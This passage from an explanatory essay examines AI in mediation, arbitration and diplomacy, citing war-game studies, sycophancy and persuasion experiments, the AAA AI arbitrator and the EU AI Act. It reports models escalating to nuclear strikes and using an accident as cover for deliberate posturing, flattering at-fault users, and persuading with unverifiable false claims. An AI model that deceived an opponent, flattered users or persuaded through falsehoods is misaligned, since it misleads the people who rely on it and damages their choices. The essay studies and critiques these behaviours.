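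The rest probably comes from what the researchers told the model and what they rewarded. Touchent made launching the winning move and did not mention civilians in the instructions. Payne rewarded the more aggressive side with territory and gave each model an opponent that also escalated. Alarming words alone seem to matter less. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear action, including threats, only 4.2 percentage points more often.

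It is also unclear how people would have played these games. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, though they cite an earlier US-China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security specialists. Payne argues that simulations can help researchers study crises if they first find out where models do and don't reason like people. His 21 games were enough to reveal large patterns, but he doesn't claim statistical confidence for every result.

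A government would also combine any model it used with its own instructions, documents and staff. Jensen and colleagues say that each such system needs its own tests because it may behave differently from the model alone.

For mediation, these games may be more useful as evidence about AI systems' skills than about their intentions. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for the start of an attack, and chose to de-escalate. A mediator needs to spot this kind of misunderstanding. But in another game, Claude recognised a dangerous spiral and escalated anyway because it expected rivals around the world to exploit any retreat, a reputational concern that a mediator would not have.

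After an accident, a side could have announced publicly that its move was unintended, but its opponent had no way to check. In some games, the models exploited the confusion instead. One wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A mediator with trusted access to both sides' records could also have confirmed which moves were accidents, as in the feud between Jane's and John's trading agents.

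### How diplomats use AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has built a peace-agreement simulator to help Western diplomats in talks about the war in Ukraine. The simulator draws on expert data, media analysis and an archive of 374 past peace agreements, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which summarised a report in *The Economist*. After a user enters their priorities, the model drafts an agreement and estimates how acceptable its terms would be to the main parties.

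Such estimates would help a mediator look for terms that both sides could accept. They would be just as useful to one side's negotiator, who could look for the most demanding text the other side might still sign.

The estimates also have to come from public information and expert opinion, because neither government will enter its real limits into the software. A model may learn what successful deals look like from an archive of signed agreements, but the archive leaves out failed talks, so it can't be used to check whether the failed proposals were any different from the signed ones. CSIS plans to add game theory so that the simulator can account for the parties' motives.

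The choice of model may also affect the estimates. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, quoted by UNIAN, says that in simulations the Llama model chose force in 45% of cases while some other models were too accommodating. A simulator could therefore make a government look more warlike, or more willing to compromise, than it is. If a mediator used the estimates to warn one side that the other would reject a demand, Kydd's argument suggests that the side being warned might not believe the mediator unless the mediator favoured it.

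Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, described a more partisan use at a conference in November 2026. In TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*, he said a user can ask an AI system to draft a diplomatic agreement and then ask, "How can this agreement better reflect Russia's stance". He called AI "a very important tool" for preparing for negotiations.

A government that asks its model only to strengthen its own position is using it for advocacy rather than mediation. A mediator would have to ask the same question for both countries and look for a text that answered both. If each government uses only its own advocate, the two drafts may move further apart, however quickly the models write them. The Israeli and Palestinian organisers avoided this by ranking each statement by its level of support in the group that liked it least.

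It is unclear whether Dmitriev uses AI in this way himself. UNN's *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026) reports that he was using AI to work on the agreement with Ukraine. But the remarks TASS quotes are about diplomatic agreements in general, and the Romanian news site Gândul notes that he did not say whether he had used AI in the talks with the United States. Minval Politika's *У Путина заявили, что ИИ помогает готовиться к переговорам* (2026) adds that he stressed the need to check the models' output.

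His example still matters because the side that writes the first draft can shape the negotiation. According to Gândul, a 28-point American peace plan from a year earlier was reportedly based on a document that Russians had written and given to American officials. European and Ukrainian leaders objected that the plan favoured Moscow.

### Human–machine peacemaking

Software already helps some peacemakers. *AI for peace* (Giovanardi, 2024) describes digital dialogues about Sudan that the Finnish peace organisation CMI held in July 2023, in which AI helped analyse what large numbers of people had said. It also lists drones and satellite images that can reveal ceasefire violations, systems that warn of coming violence, and tools that use past agreements to help with drafting.

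In all these cases, from Sudan to Ukraine, the software supports human mediators, negotiators or observers, and no AI system mediates between warring parties on its own. Governments keep much of their diplomacy secret, so someone may have tried this without disclosing it.

Hirblinger argues for human-machine hybrids and against two opposite kinds of overconfidence. One, which he calls "human hubris", is the belief that peacemaking is an art for experienced statesmen in which machines have no place. He illustrates this old-fashioned image with a report that negotiators worked out part of the Iran nuclear deal in a wood-panelled room in Geneva, after all non-essential technical equipment had been removed to prevent leaks.

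Mediators gain much of their influence by bringing the parties information they lack, and the flood of online messages weakens that advantage. The messages can also make a mediator feel close to events while making the overall pattern harder to see.

"Machine hubris" is the belief that software could forecast wars like the weather, write whole peace agreements and eventually replace the mediator. Hirblinger distinguishes a conflict's objective causes, such as poverty or military aggression, from its subjective ones, such as each side's story about who started it. A program can search a million messages for those stories, but the parties still have to agree on enough of a shared account to reach a settlement.

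He wants researchers to examine how much the mediator and the software each contribute to a decision, how people interpret what the software reports about public opinion, and who gains power from the software. For example, if only one delegation has a simulator that estimates what the other will accept, that delegation can hold out for more. A mediator could give both delegations the same simulator, but each might then use it to push the other toward the worst deal it would accept.

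## What can go wrong when people hand a dispute to a machine?

Diplomats who use a simulator have colleagues to check its output, but most people who take a quarrel to an AI system do so alone, often without telling the other side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI system for relationship advice.

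### An assistant that hears only one side

Suppose Jane describes the broken camera to a chatbot before she answers John. The chatbot has only her account, and its developer has probably trained it partly on which answers users like. An answer that takes her side will please her, and John isn't there to object.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorse a user's actions. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all by writers the forum had blamed. On average, the models still endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

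They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the second varied whether participants were told that a person or an AI system had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past in a live chat with an approving or disapproving model. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

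| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imagined quarrel, warm or mechanical reply** | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| **Imagined quarrel, reply from "a person" or "an AI"** | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| **Own past conflict, live chat** | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants' willingness to make repairs fell by about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.5 in the third. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues covered only these two experiments. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

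These experiments had no neutral group, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to repair.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery narrows people's attention to themselves. In an exploratory analysis, they found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A later experiment casts some doubt on this explanation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in conflict scenarios, with 1,099 participants. After one conversation, people who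 had talked to the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two findings would be consistent if much of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving replies, which brought up the other person's view.

Flattery could do more damage if both parties receive it. In the camera dispute, Jane and John each gave her an even chance in court, so any payment between 60 and 140 dollars suited both. Now suppose each party's assistant persuades its user that they have an 80% chance of winning. Jane expects 120 dollars from a hearing (80% of 200, less 40 in costs) and won't accept less. John expects to lose 80 (20% of 200, plus 40) and won't pay more. They go to court, although a settlement would still have left both better off. No one has tested this with real disputants, and Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they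 felt, not how likely they were to win.

Software built for lawyers can have a similar problem. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a nonbinding decision based on that party's own submissions. It could correct a client's overconfidence if the lawyer enters evidence for both sides. If each side enters only its best evidence, both may expect to win. A mediator could avoid this by having the parties agree on one set of evidence to enter into the simulator.

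Changing the assistant's tone is unlikely to help, since warm and mechanical replies had much the same effect on people's willingness to repair the relationship. Labeling a reply as AI-written didn't help either, because participants trusted it less but were influenced just as much. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, which is a particular concern for a service that advertises its neutrality.

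Developers also have little commercial reason to remove sycophancy, because participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose that regulators require audits before release, and that developers train models on longer-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. Bergen and Kraus's stricter checker more than halved the share of flattering messages, so designers can reduce sycophancy if they look for it. An assistant could also ask Jane what John would say, and decline to judge the dispute until it had heard from him.

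### A mediator that persuades too well

A system that hears both parties can influence both of them. Human mediators do this too, for instance by asking one party what she would do if the judge didn't believe her. Persuasion becomes dangerous when the mediator has its own incentive to reach a settlement, as a program does if its operator rewards it for settlements.

The best evidence of how well current models persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

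AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI system still beat them by 4.1 points after they had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place.

The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly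 tell when a persuader was making things up.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI system increased it by about 21 pence.

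This research did not test mediation. A party to a dispute has more at stake than a pound, knows some of the facts at first hand and may have a lawyer, and a mediator has to persuade two people who want opposite things. But Jane probably knows little about consumer law, and the AI systems outperformed human persuaders by more among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). If a mediator sent her 37 claims about her legal position, several could easily be false without her noticing.

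The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This matters more for a contract than for an opinion, which a person can change back. If Jane has signed away her claim for 20 dollars, she may be bound by the agreement long after she stops finding the arguments for it convincing.

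A cooling-off period would give her time to reconsider. The experiments don't show how long it should be, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions right after the conversation and then not again for months. The evidence for limiting the length and speed of a mediator's messages is stronger, though the program would still be as persuasive as a champion debater. An operator could also require the program to give both parties the same factual claims, with a checkable source for each, and could stop rewarding it for settlements.

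### Who can read what a party tells the system?

A mediator can find better terms if the parties are candid. In the oil field example, they had reason to be honest only because the mediator kept their reports secret, and software may not keep such reports secret.

Suppose John admits to the mediator that he wrapped the camera in a single sheet of newspaper. If Jane found out, her chance of winning in court might rise from 50% to 90%. John's expected loss at a hearing would then rise from 140 dollars to 220. If they settled and split the gains equally, he would pay 180 dollars instead of 100. Either way, a leak costs him 80 dollars. If candour is worth 10 dollars to him because it makes a settlement more likely, he should admit it only if he thinks the chance of a leak is below one in eight.

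John may not stop to make that calculation. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people already disclose more to AI systems than to other people. John may therefore admit something to a patient, friendly program that he would not have told a human mediator, before he has asked who can read it.

The operator is usually the first outsider who can read what John tells the AI mediator. Its staff may review conversations to investigate faults or complaints, and it may use them to train later models. If the operator also runs the marketplace where John sells cameras, his admission could affect his seller's account. A contract can forbid these uses and set a date for deleting the conversations, but John has to rely on the operator to comply.

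A company that runs an AI mediator may promise to delete its records, but a court can order it to keep them. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers wanted evidence for their copyright case against the company. The users who wrote those chats were not parties to the case.

Many legal systems protect what people say in mediation from use in court, but legislators wrote these rules with human mediators in mind. The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that several US states have adopted, defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation". A program that works alone may fall outside that definition, so what people tell it might not be protected. If a human mediator runs the session and uses the program as a tool, the parties have a better argument for protection.

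John's admission could also reach Jane through the mediator's messages. If one model can read both private conversations, it may repeat a detail from John's when it writes to Jane, or she may draw it out with a clever question. Designers can reduce this risk by using a separate copy of the model for each party and passing only the necessary figures to the program that computes the terms. But a mediator needs more than figures to explain its proposals in ordinary language, and the other side could infer private details from each explanation.

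The parties also need to know how their information may be used later. Someone who tests a case on the Resolution Simulator may reveal its weakest points to the organisation that later administers the arbitration. That person should be told clearly whether the arbitrator could ever see those entries.

### When one side is weaker

A program that applies the Nash bargaining solution gives more to the party who can better withstand a fight, even when it makes no errors. A biased program, or one that only the stronger side knows how to use, would widen the gap.

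Skill in writing for the machine may give one party an advantage. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) advises parties who use an AI-assisted arbitration service to write with "AI readability in mind", with clear headings and exhibits in a logical order. A company with a legal department can do this easily, but a builder who agreed changes to a job by telephone may have nothing to upload, even if his account is true.

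Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could strengthen those who can afford the best systems and the companies that build them, which decide what positions their models will argue for. In dispute resolution, the party that chooses the mediator may gain in a similar way. A retailer with 10,000 complaints a year can pick the service that saves it the most money, while each customer uses it once and has nothing to compare it with. The service could favour the retailer even without instructions to do so, if it has information about which party might cancel the contract.

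Cultural bias is harder to detect, because a mediator's idea of good behaviour may look neutral to people who share it. A program that expects an early, direct apology could mark down a party who shows regret by sending a relative to talk. SoCRATES found an early hint of such bias, though only with simulated parties. Norms about apology, blame and family duty differ between countries, but the sycophancy experiments recruited only people in the United States, and the researchers used a Reddit forum's votes to decide who was in the wrong.

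The operator of an automated mediator could pressure a party to accept a settlement without arguing for it. The operator could show a countdown, make "accept" the largest button, or tell the party that most people in their position agree. A tired or poor party is likely to give in first. Price can also push people to accept, if an automated process is the only one they can afford.

An operator can test for some of these problems by running the same dispute twice, with the parties' names, nationalities and writing styles exchanged, and checking whether the proposed terms change. It can also compare what first-time users and repeat customers receive in similar cases, and publish the results. Neither test would show whether a customer felt free to refuse, so the operator should also offer a human mediator at no extra cost and not hold that choice against anyone who makes it.

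### The AI arbitrator and its human reviewer

The American Arbitration Association also runs one of the most prominent automated systems now in use. In November 2025, the association and its international division opened an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Its decisions bind the parties, so it automates arbitration rather than mediation, but it is an example of how a cautious institution divides the work between software and people.

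According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), a case proceeds as follows:

1. The claimant uploads exhibits and legal authorities, the system drafts descriptions that the claimant can edit, and the other side responds.
2. The association assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either party may object.
3. The system writes a summary of the case, and both parties check it and comment.
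4. The arbitrator reviews the summary and the comments, and confirms the structure for the legal analysis.
5. The system writes the analysis and a draft award.
6. The arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the outcome, changes them if necessary and issues the award.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained its AI system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards. A party that declines to use the system gets the ordinary process. "No one can force you to do it," an AAA representative said in a webinar summarised by Mayer Brown (2025). That protects a party who is free to choose when the dispute arises, but it would offer less protection to a subcontractor whose customer had made agreeing to use the system a condition of getting the job.

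The parties' check on the summary is a good safeguard because they know the facts and can catch the system's mistakes early. The arbitrator's check on the draft award is harder to evaluate. In early tests that the association cites, the process cut costs by about 35–45% and time by 20–25%, presumably in part because people did less of the reading and writing. A fluent draft could also anchor an arbitrator, as Westermann and colleagues feared GPT-4's drafts would anchor mediators.

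The savings alone don't show whether arbitrators catch mistakes. The association could test this by inserting errors, such as a misread deadline or a missing invoice, into some practice drafts and counting how many the arbitrators correct. It could also publish how often arbitrators change the outcome. If they almost never do, the system may be very accurate or the review may be very light, and the practice drafts would help show which.

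According to Dechert, the association considers the system unsuitable for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts, although it planned to extend the system beyond construction later in 2026. It left multi-party cases, cross-border disputes and "cultural nuances" to future phases. Most disputes in which people want a mediator, such as those between flatmates or former spouses, have several of these features.

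### Who is responsible for a bad settlement?

When the AI arbitrator makes a mistake, one person is answerable. McCormack, writing as the association's president, says that the human arbitrator must find and correct any deficiency, and that "every award remains the human arbitrator's award". A mediated settlement has no such person behind it, because the parties agree to it themselves. Suppose an automated mediator wrongly tells Jane that she has almost no chance in court, and she therefore accepts 20 dollars instead of the 60 that a hearing was worth to her.

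John may have done nothing wrong. Courts can set aside an agreement that one party obtained by fraud or threats, but they are more reluctant when a third party made the false statement and the other side relied on the deal in good faith. Jane would probably do better to pursue the operator.

One Canadian case suggests that Jane might succeed. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against Air Canada after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the company responsible for everything on its website. But the passenger was Air Canada's customer, and the chatbot had misstated the airline's own fare rule. An independent mediation service would probably have terms of use in which Jane accepts that its estimates may be wrong.

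Legislators could limit such terms. Dechert reports that in May 2026 New York lawmakers were considering a bill to make chatbot operators liable for output that amounts to practising law without a licence. A rule like that could discourage services from giving legal estimates. Jane would then be safe from a bad estimate, but she might have no idea what her claim was worth.

The operator could blame the company that supplied the model, and that company could reply that the operator wrote the instructions. A contract between them can settle who finally pays, but Jane shouldn't have to work this out before she can claim. It would be simpler to make the operator answerable to her first, because the operator chose the model, set its goals and holds the records.

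Those records also conflict with confidentiality. A human mediator's private talks usually leave little trace, so a party who complains of pressure has only her own account as evidence. Software can keep every message, which makes misconduct much easier to prove, but the same record may contain John's admission about the newspaper. An operator could keep the transcripts encrypted for a fixed period and release only the disputed passages to a judge or an independent reviewer. That would protect most secrets and still let Jane show what the mediator told her.

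### Consent in mediators' professional standards

Mediators' professional rules already address much of this. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which the American Arbitration Association and two other American bodies adopted in 2005, put self-determination first. They define it as a "voluntary, uncoerced decision" in which each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome.

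A party to mediation has to consent twice, first to the mediation and then to the terms of any settlement. In arbitration a party consents only once, and the human arbitrator's review partly makes up for this loss of control. The main safeguard in mediation is the party's ability to refuse, so anything that weakens that ability, such as a false claim or a countdown clock, does more damage than it would in arbitration.

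To give informed consent to an automated mediator, Jane would need to know at least that she is dealing with software, who pays for it, who can read her messages, and what its operator rewards it for. She would also need to know that she can leave without a penalty. If all this is in a long page of terms that she accepts with one click, she may not learn any of it.

The Model Standards also forbid mediators to undermine the parties' self-determination for reasons such as higher settlement rates. Training a program to maximise settlements, as in the last stage of ProMediAgent's training, builds in that incentive. A human mediator can be told to resist it, but with software the developer has to change the objective and then test whether the behaviour has changed.

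The Standards don't have the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts them, and they are written for human mediators. A software company that calls its product a "resolution assistant" may not have agreed to follow them. Courts, consumer agencies and employers could still require compliance in their contracts with providers.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than voluntary standards, but how far it covers mediation is unclear. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 8(a) includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. It also includes systems intended for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The Act permits high-risk systems if their providers manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

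An AI arbitrator that drafts awards would fit this description well. A mediator that estimates Jane's chances in court also applies law to facts, so it may be covered. A blind-bidding program only compares two numbers, and a tool that softens insults doesn't interpret law. The Act's preamble narrows the category to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. A signed settlement normally has such effects, but an informal agreement between flatmates about the washing-up probably doesn't.

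In May 2026 the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a system whose intended purpose falls within Annex III stays in that high-risk category even if a person intervenes, because human oversight is one of the duties and doesn't exempt a system from the others.

A provider may instead claim an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, lists the four grounds:

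- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Commission wants providers to read these grounds narrowly. Software that indexes exhibits would probably qualify. Drafting an award goes well beyond preparation. A case summary can also determine the outcome if it leaves out a party's best point, though a provider might argue that it is only preparatory.

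The chatbot that Jane consults at home is unlikely to fall under point 8(a), because the category depends on what the provider intended the system for. A general-purpose assistant doesn't become a dispute resolution system just because she asks it who is right. The rule may therefore not cover one-sided advice from such assistants, even though Cheng and colleagues have the most direct evidence that this kind of advice harms reconciliation.

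Where point 8(a) does apply, providers have gained more time. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act less than a month before then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems classified under Annex III. Systems already on the market by that date generally become subject to the duties only if their design later changes significantly. A company that launches an AI mediator in Europe before December 2027 may therefore be able to run it for some time afterwards without meeting the duties, although contract, consumer and data protection law apply from the first day.
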